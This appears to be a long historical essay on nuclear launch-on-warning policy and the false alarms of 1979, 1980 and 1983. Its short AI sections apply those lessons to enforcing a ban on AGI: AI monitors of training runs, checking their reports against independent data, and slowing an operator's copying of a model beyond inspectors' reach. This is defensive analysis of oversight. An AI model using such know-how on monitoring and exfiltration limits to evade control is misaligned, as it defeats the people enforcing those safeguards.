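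If the two sensors fail independently, they will very rarely give false alarms at the same time. In 1969, a White House analyst expected about one false alarm a year from a new warning satellite. Suppose that a radar also produces one a year, at random. The chance that the radar's false alarm comes within 15 minutes of the satellite's is about 1 in 35,000, so the two would coincide roughly once in 35,000 years. The McDonnell Douglas analysts reasoned in the same way and called the probability "infinitesimal".

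The calculation fails if a single fault can affect both reports. Satellite and radar data must be combined in a computer somewhere, and an error there could imitate both sensors. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Pentagon that Congress ordered, notes that a third party might hack the warning system and insert false data. American procedure therefore adds human checks. Analysts ask whether an attack makes sense given the international situation, and officers confer before anyone calls the president.

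The second sensor also adds delay, because the radars cannot see a missile until it rises above their horizon. The United States can wait for them because its radars are far forward, on the territory of allies as well as its own. The Soviet Union had no equivalent sites. Podvig writes that Soviet satellites could confirm an attack independently but could not lengthen the time for a decision, because the radar report would still arrive very late. A Soviet leader who launched on warning would have had to trust one kind of sensor or decide almost instantly.

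### What a country loses by waiting

Firing early is attractive mainly because it saves weapons that cannot move. A submarine at sea is very hard to find, and a bomber can take off, but a missile in a silo stays where the enemy knows it is. In 1970, American officials worried that the Soviet Union would put several accurate warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles to destroy the silos of the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile.

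Paul Nitze, then a member of the American arms-control delegation, saw three ways to deal with this. The United States could build the ability to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and move entirely to sea. He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a severe crisis but feared that the country might be forced into it. As his list shows, the deadline depended on where a country kept its missiles. A witness recalled Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in the 1960s, saying furiously that the country would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack.

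Chambers and colleagues think the loss from waiting is now fairly small in most circumstances. If an enemy attacked a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of land-based missiles, as well as its submarines. It has also reduced each land-based missile to a single warhead, which makes a silo a less rewarding target. The pressure to fire would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely.

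Waiting can also mean losing targets. In the 1960s, American planners assigned Minuteman missiles to about 600 "time-urgent" Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, to destroy the weapons there before they could be used. But an enemy that has just launched an attack has already emptied many of its silos. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, raised this objection in 1979, soon after launch under attack entered the American war plan. He found that the missiles in this option were aimed largely at "empty Soviet silos", and added that their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. Launch under attack would have rushed the president into a decision for rather little military gain.

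The possible loss of the president is the hardest part to dismiss. A leader who expects to be dead in ten minutes may feel they must decide now, even if the submarines are safe. Better communications and a successor who is ready to act would reduce that pressure. According to a Pentagon study under President Carter, confidence in launch under attack would require a way to transfer authority quickly to somebody who was safe and properly briefed.

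### The Soviet decision to wait

The Soviet Union did not seriously examine its nuclear strategy until the second half of the 1960s, when missile design bureaus were fighting over which weapons to build next. A high-level commission studied the dispute, which insiders called the "small civil war". Podvig writes that the commission considered launch on warning but recommended riding out an attack and retaliating afterwards.

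There were good technical reasons for this. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so Soviet planners expected many of their missiles to survive. Soviet radars could not provide enough warning, and the force could still retaliate after losing most of its launchers. The planners put the money into stronger silos and a command system that could get an order through during an attack. The designers also required the probability of an unauthorised launch to be about as low as that of a catastrophic asteroid collision, although nobody could have tested whether they achieved this.

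In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began adding the ability to launch under attack, as it used the term, by building missiles that could fly through the aftermath of a nuclear blast. Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, wrote in notes published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) that hardening the missiles cost as much as building the hardened silos had in the early 1970s. Riding out the attack remained the primary option, partly because it gave leaders more time.

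The preliminary command readied the forces without launching anything, which allowed Soviet leaders to wait. When an alarm reached the General Staff, the system labelled it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. After the leaders issued the command, the General Staff would wait for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions. The leaders could still choose not to respond, perhaps even after a single explosion if they thought it was an accident. As far as Podvig knows, this step could not be skipped, and the General Secretary could not take it alone.

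The nearest American equivalent was the bomber. Around 1960, officials who doubted that the country should launch missiles on warning pointed out that bombers could be recalled. Under President Reagan's later nuclear directive, the United States was to be ready to send up its bombers on warning, but not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". Planners in both countries wanted a useful, reversible response to an uncertain alarm. The American version is now slower because the bombers are no longer on daily alert.

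Some evidence suggests that the Soviet Union did rely on launch on warning. Blair argued that it became central to the Soviet posture as the sensors improved. In 1970, the chief Soviet arms negotiator told the Americans that new warning systems would let governments launch their silo-based missiles before an enemy's strike landed. American intelligence under Carter reported that up to 70 per cent of the Soviet land-based missile force could be ready to launch in about three minutes.

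Those three minutes are weak evidence, however, because launching under attack also requires speed. Podvig told the National Security Archive that a missile could launch two and a half to three minutes after surviving a nuclear strike. The negotiator also had a reason to make Soviet missiles sound hard to destroy. Khromov's account fits the design of the command system better. But Podvig acknowledges that the system technically permitted a true launch on warning, so evidence of what Soviet leaders planned cannot show what they would have done.

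### Russian, American and Chinese policy today

Russia's published doctrine now includes launch on warning. The 2020 version reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024, the government added reliable data on a massive launch or take-off of "air and space attack means", which extends the condition beyond ballistic missiles. Podvig reads both versions as clearly allowing a launch based only on warning data. He also thinks the provisions may be meant to make an attacker less certain. He doubts that the launch procedure itself has changed, since geography still gives Russia very little time.

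The United States keeps the option to launch on warning, but Chambers and colleagues report that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it to deter an attack. The president may wait as long as he or she likes. George W. Bush as a candidate and Barack Obama as president both criticized the posture, but neither changed it. The law still leaves the decision to the president alone. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), military advisers can offer counsel but must transmit the president's order.

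China appears to be moving towards launch on warning. The Pentagon's December 2025 report judged that China "probably made progress" in 2024 on what it calls an early warning counterstrike, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. According to Erickson (2025), a specialist on the Chinese military, China can detect a missile within 90 seconds and issue an alert within three to four minutes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon also believes China has loaded missiles into more than 100 silos for such a counterstrike. In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, and the Heritage Foundation describes this as a sign that they could launch rapidly from silos.

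These are American assessments, and their original wording is full of "probably" and "likely". A rapid-firing test shows that the crews and missiles can fire quickly, but that ability would also be useful for launching under attack. China's arsenal is still much smaller than the American or Russian one. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600 warheads, with more in production. A country with a smaller force in fixed silos has more to lose by waiting, which may explain China's interest in launch on warning.

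### The arguments for and against keeping the option

Supporters of launch on warning want an attacker to fear that the silos will be empty when the warheads arrive. Harold Brown, later Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that this would make an attack on Minuteman "relatively risky and unattractive". Chambers and colleagues add that a president with only minutes to decide might respond on a huge scale, and that an attacker could not be confident of controlling what followed.

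The threat works even if the president never intends to carry it out, provided the other side isn't sure. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, remarked in the 1970s that it was no disadvantage to appear irrational to the Soviets on this point. In 1975, analysts at the RAND Corporation recommended that the United States develop the ability to launch before impact but not announce a policy of doing so. They didn't think the survival of the missiles was important enough to require such a launch. The Air Force planned to demonstrate the capability by firing a Minuteman in response to a satellite warning, but the Pentagon cancelled the test, perhaps because it was too controversial.

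A bluff of this kind still needs working equipment and trained people. Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, while officials in Washington were still debating whether it was wise. A state might want its enemies to believe it could launch on warning, because that belief could deter an attack, but the crews who make the threat believable also make a mistaken launch possible.

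Critics think the chance of a mistake is too high for a decision that nobody can reverse. Odom wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls launch on warning the riskiest scenario because a malfunction or provocation could cause a global catastrophe. It also warns of a growing danger from cyberattacks on the sensors. The Carter administration's analysts objected to the rush itself, writing that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but shouldn't have to.

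Chambers and colleagues respond that officers recognized every past false warning as false before it reached a presidential decision, and they consider a massive launch when there is no threat extremely unlikely. They worry more about mistakes during a real war, when damaged sensors and confused reports could lead a president to misjudge what the enemy had done. They also consider the opposite error, in which a president hesitates and the enemy strikes again.

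The absence of a mistaken launch is encouraging, but it isn't enough to show that one is "extremely unlikely". Launch under attack entered the American war plan in October 1979. Forty-seven years without a mistaken launch would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an annual risk of up to about 6 per cent. The true figure is probably far lower, because a mistake would have to go undetected through several checks and a president would then have to believe it. But this assumes that the checks are reliable, and a crisis would strain them most.

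The critics have the better argument against relying on launch on warning, and most of its defenders agree. The two sides still disagree about whether to give up the option altogether. Chambers and colleagues would keep it for its deterrent value while making forces and communications more survivable. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, urges the Russian and American presidents to abandon it together and stop rehearsing it. A joint decision would ease some of the worry about losing deterrence, but it would be hard to verify, because a missile that can launch in three minutes looks the same whether or not the president has promised not to launch on warning.

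### Deadlines for an AI enforcement system

Leaders had little time to decide on a nuclear response partly because states chose to rely on missiles in known locations and on a command system that might not survive an attack. Fear of losing those forces can also push a state towards automation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect the states most worried about their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky autonomous systems. They also note that automation, used well, can give people more time to decide by processing information faster.

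None of these writers discusses a ban on AGI, but the same reasoning suggests that the ban's designers should ask what they would lose by waiting for a person to decide, and whether they could reduce that loss. Suppose a monitor reports a forbidden training run at a registered data centre, and an official needs an hour to review the evidence. During that hour the run would continue, and the operator might copy the model to somewhere the inspectors could not reach.

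The copying is the more urgent danger, and the designer can set limits in advance to slow it down. If the rules limit the building's outgoing connection to 10 megabytes per second, copying a one-terabyte model over it would take about 28 hours. The official would have time to ask for a second kind of evidence, such as electricity readings. The system could also save the run's progress and pause it while waiting for an answer, which would be much easier to undo than destroying the chips.

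These precautions have drawbacks. The connection limit would inconvenience every lawful user of the building, and somebody could still carry a disk out. An automatic pause would also coerce an operator who might be innocent, so its length would need a strict limit. None of these precautions would help with a secret site that had never accepted the rules.

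## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

About a month after launch under attack entered the American war plan, screens at the country's main warning centre falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. False attacks appeared on American screens three more times in May and June 1980. None of these alarms led to the conference call that would have brought in the president, but bomber crews ran to start their engines during two of them. Declassified papers show, almost minute by minute, how officers handled computer warnings that their sensors contradicted.

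Four command centres assessed such warnings. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed data from every satellite and radar and sent the results to the other three. These were Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup centre in Maryland. All three also had direct feeds from the satellites and from some of the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so they could compare part of the original data with NORAD's summary.

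### Three levels of conference call

When a warning came in, the centres discussed it by telephone. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe three levels of call in their report to the Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

A missile display conference brought together the duty officers. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. The senators counted four of these in 1979 and 1980. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened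 one.

Every routine call followed either a real physical event that the sensors had picked up or a change to the sensors themselves. Computers and communications equipment also produced false information. NORAD's staff thought this happened two or three times a year, but they kept no record of it before June 1980, though they counted the sensors' mistakes carefully.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a falling rocket body registered as a missile on a radar on the Oregon coast. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and the possible tracks of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, concerned missiles that appeared in the warning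 data but did not exist.

### The test attack of 9 November 1979

Defence secretary Harold Brown explained the November alarm in a memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*. A simulated attack, meant for testing, had entered NORAD's live warning system, which automatically sent it to the other centres. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles.

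NORAD's officers could not immediately tell that the attack was not real, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid, while the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. The conference dismissed the threat in less than six minutes.

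By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. This conflicts with a New York Times report, repeated in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, that missile bases went on a low-level alert. Brown had better information than the newspaper, but he also had a reason to sound reassuring.

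According to the National Security Archive, a simulation that was already running to test NORAD's new computers somehow crossed into the live display. The Archive calls it a distortion to say that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, the popular version that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander still did not know how the simulation had reached the live display. He told the Air Force chief of staff that his investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

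Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reportedly almost woke the president to tell him that a nuclear war had begun. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in 1996 that Brzezinski had told him the story. In Gates's version, William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, rang Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to 9 November.

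That date is doubtful. Officers dismissed the November alarm in under six minutes, which leaves little time for three telephone calls and the waits between them. The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits the story better in some respects. It began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour, and the screens showed 200 and then 2,020 missiles. But the June date is only a guess based on the times and numbers, and Gates's version also mentions the exercise tape, which was part of the November alarm.

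There is firm evidence that Odom received a night call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had phoned him at 4 a.m. that day, 3 October, about the missile supposedly heading for the sea off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he found the call chilling and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

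### The failed chip of 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other centres a test message to confirm that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In May 1980, a small computer that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. Hart and Goldwater report that investigators traced the fault to a single 46-cent chip.

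The false numbers differed from centre to centre:

| | SAC | Pentagon | Backup centre | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 for six seconds | None | 9,000, about as briefly | None |
| 3 June | 2, then 200 submarine missiles; later 2,020 land-based missiles | 200 submarine missiles; later 220 land-based missiles | None | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 land-based missiles | 6 | 2,020 | None |

The explanation is incomplete. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, points out that random 2s do not quite account for the 9,000 missiles or the 6. Brown also told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

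The numbers on 28 May vanished too quickly for anyone to act. The alarm on 3 June lasted much longer, and Podvig has reconstructed it from accounts that do not entirely agree. At 2:25 a.m., SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Hart and Goldwater write that SAC called NORAD and learned that it had no sign of a launch, though Podvig found no other account that mentions this call. At 2:27, SAC's duty controller sounded the klaxon and sent all alert crews to their bombers and tanker aircraft to start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later. The screen went blank, and SAC's commander had the engines turned off but kept the crews on board.

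SAC's screen then showed 2,020 land-based missiles at 2:31, and the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine missiles at 2:37. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference at 2:39. Soon his screen showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40, but the duty officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference at 2:49.

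This set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off at 2:51. The president's airborne command post had already taxied into position when the Pentagon's watch officer told its crew to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the defence secretary. NORAD issued a formal "no" at 2:54, the conference ended at 2:57, and SAC ended its alert a minute later. The incident lasted 33 minutes.

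Three days later, NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault when the false numbers returned. It had installed a program to catch the error, but it did not work. SAC sounded the klaxon again within two minutes, and the crews started their engines. This time the Pentagon went no further than a missile display conference, as Odom wrote that day in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The conference ended after two minutes. The false numbers continued for another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display.

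### Why quiet sensors did not end the alert

The officers suspected almost at once that the June warnings were false. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, and that the duty officers could see from the beginning that no sensor had detected anything. They also noticed that the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and that the attacks shown differed from one centre to another.

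SAC acted anyway because its rules required the duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explains that in the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, where a surprise attack could not destroy them. By the time of the false alarms, the bombers waited on the ground, so their crews had to prepare to escape on every warning, however doubtful. If the officer had spent several minutes checking a warning, a submarine-launched missile might have destroyed the bombers before they could take off.

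A quiet sensor also has to be checked, because it may mean either that there are no missiles or that the sensor or its line to the command centre has failed. On 3 June NORAD could confirm that its sensors were working, but it could not explain the numbers on SAC's screen. NORAD's own equipment was causing the error, but the false missiles never appeared on NORAD's screen, which got its information by a different route. Nothing in the command post showed what NORAD was sending to everyone else, so the people SAC would naturally ask about the display could not see the problem.

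Officers dismissed the alarm of 9 November in six minutes but took 33 to dismiss the one of 3 June, even though the November attack was much more convincing. It came from a scenario written to simulate a real attack, while the June numbers were close to gibberish. The November alarm was probably quicker to dismiss because NORAD could see the false attack on its own screens and compare it with its sensors. In June, the faulty chip kept producing new numbers after each reassurance, and nobody knew where they were coming from.

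### Checklists and judgement

Podvig thinks the officers gave far too much weight to a display of random numbers. He sees no reasonable explanation for raising the call to a threat assessment conference if everyone was convinced the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer raised it to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation much too generous, since NORAD had already rejected the warning more than once and the senators never asked why the officers could not have stopped earlier.

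He suspects that the officers kept going because their checklists gave them a next step and no way to stop. An option such as "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this" might have helped, he writes. He is especially critical of SAC's second klaxon, on 6 June, when everybody knew that the system was producing false messages. He thinks that people who expect a Soviet attack at any minute will write that expectation into their procedures, and that it will also affect the judgement meant to correct them. He concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

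Hart and Goldwater saw the same events as a success. In their view, the electronics had failed but people had recognised the error, and the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. Brown had similarly told Carter in November that the system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. In Warrior Maven, Peter Huessy, who defends keeping land-based missiles, calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated and stresses that no missile attack conference has ever been held.

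The senators and Huessy are right that these alarms were far from causing a launch. Several more steps would have had to go wrong, and a president would have had to believe a warning that no sensor supported. But the officers could still have handled the warning badly, and Podvig's criticism is mostly about how they handled it. It is also unclear how much the outcome depended on the alarms coming at a quiet time. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have been jumpier during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time.

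The October alarm suggests that officers did not always follow their checklists. Odom wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have convened a more urgent call, with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but decided against it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. He could use his judgement because he had something to compare the warning with.

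Hart, Goldwater and Brown also worried that a real attack might be dismissed as a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater noted an air of confusion on 3 June even after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the officers could have coped with a real attack that began with stray signals. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

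### Precautions that commanders could reverse

American commanders could reverse everything they did in these alarms. The fighters and airborne command posts landed, and the bomber crews turned off their engines. Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. Hart and Goldwater considered it prudent to send crews to their aircraft, because senior leaders would still have had to make many more decisions before the crews could fly a nuclear mission.

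SAC had good reason to take precautions on very weak evidence. Reacting to a false alarm would waste some fuel and a night's sleep, while ignoring a real one could mean losing the bomber force. The same evidence would not justify a launch. But the precautions could continue after the reason for them had gone. NORAD had found the 3 June warning to be false before the Pacific command post took off, yet the aircraft stayed up for several hours.

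Precautions can also alarm the other side. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, thought the Soviets had reasonable grounds to worry and was disturbed by American complacency about false alerts.

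After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert and raise their own in response. A Pentagon official would not rule this out, saying only that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. A side that starts its engines can shut them off again, but it has no control over what an opponent concludes in the meantime.

### What changed afterwards

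NORAD's main repairs dealt directly with the causes. It stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages and added programs to check that each outgoing message matched its source data. It also added a display of what it was sending to the other centres and an alarm that sounded if it transmitted a real warning. It temporarily switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

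The centres kept a secure telephone line open so that people could overrule a false display at once. According to a NORAD paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), SAC would no longer raise the readiness of its forces until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning, or the sensors' direct feeds showed an attack. When officials declassified the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) in January 2025, they withheld the passage describing what commands should do, so some of the new procedures are still secret.

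The Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million to prevent a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm. NORAD's staff had recognised the danger before the alarm and asked for a separate test computer, but they did not get one for lack of funds.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that both kinds of failure had been preventable. It blamed the November failure on faulty procedures and the June failure on insufficient checks on outgoing messages. It traced both to a badly managed computer programme, which involved 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions and ran five years late. Eight contractors had worked for four Air Force offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had also made NORAD use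 standard military computers that were not designed to process data in real time.

Hart and Goldwater had partly blamed slow purchasing rules for the obsolete equipment and wanted to exempt warning systems from those rules. The auditors found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the false alarms. GAO later testified that its auditors had warned about the computers since 1978 and that the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the November alarm.

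The repairs removed two faults, but GAO reported in 1985 that false warnings were continuing and that NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those at the other command centres. Brown had told Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another alert.

### Checking an AI monitor's report

The June numbers were easy to doubt because the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed, yet the officers reading it were still alive. Podvig imagines a sophisticated AI's assessment in place of those numbers. He argues that a call to NORAD might not have settled whether the warning was real if NORAD's staff did not know how the AI had reached its conclusion.

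This suggests that, under a ban on AGI, a reviewer who sees only the enforcement system's own summary cannot check it. Suppose an AI monitor reports that a data centre has been training a forbidden model for nine days, and produces a chart of the computing power used. An official who studies the chart for an hour will mostly learn whether the monitor's outputs are consistent with each other. The official needs something like SAC's direct satellite feed, such as readings from the building's electricity meter that arrive over a separate line. The monitor's operators should also be able to see what the official sees, which NORAD's staff could not do on 3 June.

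The official's instructions should include the option Podvig found missing, and a safe action to go with it. An official who distrusts a report could briefly pause the training run and send an inspector. Hart and Goldwater also recommended that different people judge whether an attack is happening and respond to it. They admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally, but everyone they asked agreed. An enforcement agency could likewise keep the team that confirms a violation separate from the team that can cut the power.

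Independent data would make reviews slower and more expensive. Someone must be able to read the electricity meter, and the reading may not distinguish a forbidden job from a legitimate one that uses as much power. When the two sources disagree, the official will need time to find out which is wrong. On 3 June 1980, this took half an hour with working sensors and several experienced crews on the telephone, and engineers were still looking for the cause three days later.

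## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. During the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers had been able to check their displays against satellites that had detected nothing, but Petrov's alarm came from a satellite, so he had to decide whether to believe the sensor itself.

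Stanislav Petrov had mostly good reasons for doubting the alarm, but the many accounts that credit him with preventing a nuclear war are probably exaggerated.

### How sunlight resembled a missile launch

The satellite belonged to a warning system called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Its satellites carried infrared and visible-light sensors. According to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), these could detect a burning rocket motor against space, but not against the Earth. The satellites therefore watched the American missile fields from far to one side, so that the fields appeared near the edge of the Earth's disc and a rising missile would soon have dark sky behind it.

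This grazing angle also helped to remove stray sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that infrared warning satellites look for wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. Sunlight reflected from low cloud passes down and back up through the dense lower atmosphere, so little of it reaches the satellite. A missile that has climbed 10 or 15 kilometres is above most of that air, so its exhaust shows clearly. A slanted view lengthens the light's path through the air, which absorbs even more of the reflected sunlight.

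On the night of the alarm, the same angle caused the error. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up, near the top of its orbit. A straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have reached the Sun, an alignment possible only around the equinox. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above the base acted as mirrors and reflected a concentrated beam of sunlight into the sensors, instead of scattering it in all directions as clouds normally do. The clouds were so high that little air above them could absorb the light. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the number of false missiles rose from one to five.

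Forden and colleagues acknowledge that the cloud explanation is a guess, but later events support it. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic, where it viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle. A reflection that caused a false detection by one satellite would then be invisible to the other. The official investigation also blamed the way Oko's software handled difficult lighting.

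Software can remove many reflections by checking whether they move. American satellites of the same era compared each square kilometre of the image with the same square ten seconds earlier and later. A missile would usually have moved to another square between images, while a bright cloud would have stayed in place. The Soviet satellites sent their data to the ground for processing, and a similar filter could in principle have run there. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reports that Oko's program for removing such reflections failed that night.

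The system was also new. It had begun limited operations in 1978, but the military formally accepted it for service only in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. Podvig describes repeated spacecraft malfunctions and software problems in the programme. His launch list shows that both satellites sent up earlier in 1983 had been lost by September, one after less than four months and the other without reaching its working orbit.

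### The night of the alarm

Petrov knew the software better than most duty officers would have. He was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time refining Oko's programs, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He took regular 12-hour shifts at the command centre, known as Serpukhov-15, to keep his knowledge current. He was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill.

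A siren went off, and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the alarm's reliability as "highest". The Sun Journal reported that about 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards Petrov's post on a mezzanine above the control room, and that he shouted into the intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work. Meanwhile the computer had automatically sent the alarm to the next level up, the command centre of the early-warning army.

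Within minutes the system reported four more launches, and the message on the screen changed to "missile strike". The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Operators who could view the picture from the satellite's sensors saw no missiles. Petrov then telephoned the army's command centre and reported that he judged the alarm to be false.

After that he could only wait. "Twenty-three minutes later I realised that nothing had happened," he said in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

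Accounts differ on the visual check. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, writes in a case study that poor weather made it impossible to verify the launches visually. Podvig writes only that the visual check did not confirm them. Seeing no missile is evidence against a launch only if the operator has a clear view of the missile field. Chatham House also writes that readings from other Oko satellites matched the first warning, which is hard to reconcile with a false alarm caused by a reflection that depended on the exact position of one satellite.

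### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was the number of missiles. Korducki (2025) reports in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that Petrov's training had taught him to expect hundreds in an American attack. A surprise attack has to destroy the victim's missiles before they can be launched, and five warheads, or even five missiles with several warheads each, would have left most of the Soviet force intact and able to retaliate. Petrov also assumed that a real attack would come from more than one base.

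A rough calculation shows how much this rule could matter. Suppose that one real attack in a hundred would begin with only five visible launches, while half of Oko's false alarms would also show five. Seeing five launches would then reduce the odds of a real attack by a factor of 50. This result depends heavily on the first number, which is a guess about American war plans.

Petrov distrusted the system because of his experience with it. Oko was in its first year of service, false alarms were a known problem, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. He was particularly suspicious of the "highest" reliability rating. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks to get it, and he wasn't sure that this was possible in the circumstances. Someone who knew less about the checks would probably have trusted the rating.

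Horowitz and colleagues see Petrov as someone who resisted automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without testing it. They point out that sirens and flashing red screens get an operator's attention but can also worsen this bias.

He also chose to give weight to the lack of confirmation from the visual operators, which went against his instructions. The protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's readings and treated the operators as a support service.

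Several accounts add that ground radars had detected nothing. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, for example, notes that the more reliable radars would have picked up the missiles minutes later. But Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of a flight lasting roughly half an hour. The radar screens would therefore have been empty in the first few minutes, when Petrov was deciding what to report, whether or not the attack was real. The lack of radar detections could reassure him only later.

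Finally, he thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely. He had partly learned this from the Soviet military, which generally expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war. But he had to judge for himself that the autumn of 1983 was not such a crisis. Soviet intelligence had been searching for signs of an American first strike since 1981, and on 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

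Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50 and said he had never been sure. If he thought that at the time, reporting a false alarm made sense only if wrongly confirming an attack would have been worse than wrongly dismissing one. It probably would have been, since the Soviet Union planned to retaliate even after absorbing an attack. But there is no sign that he reasoned this way, and he told the BBC that nobody could have corrected his mistake. Nearly everything known about his thinking comes from interviews many years later, when he knew he had been right.

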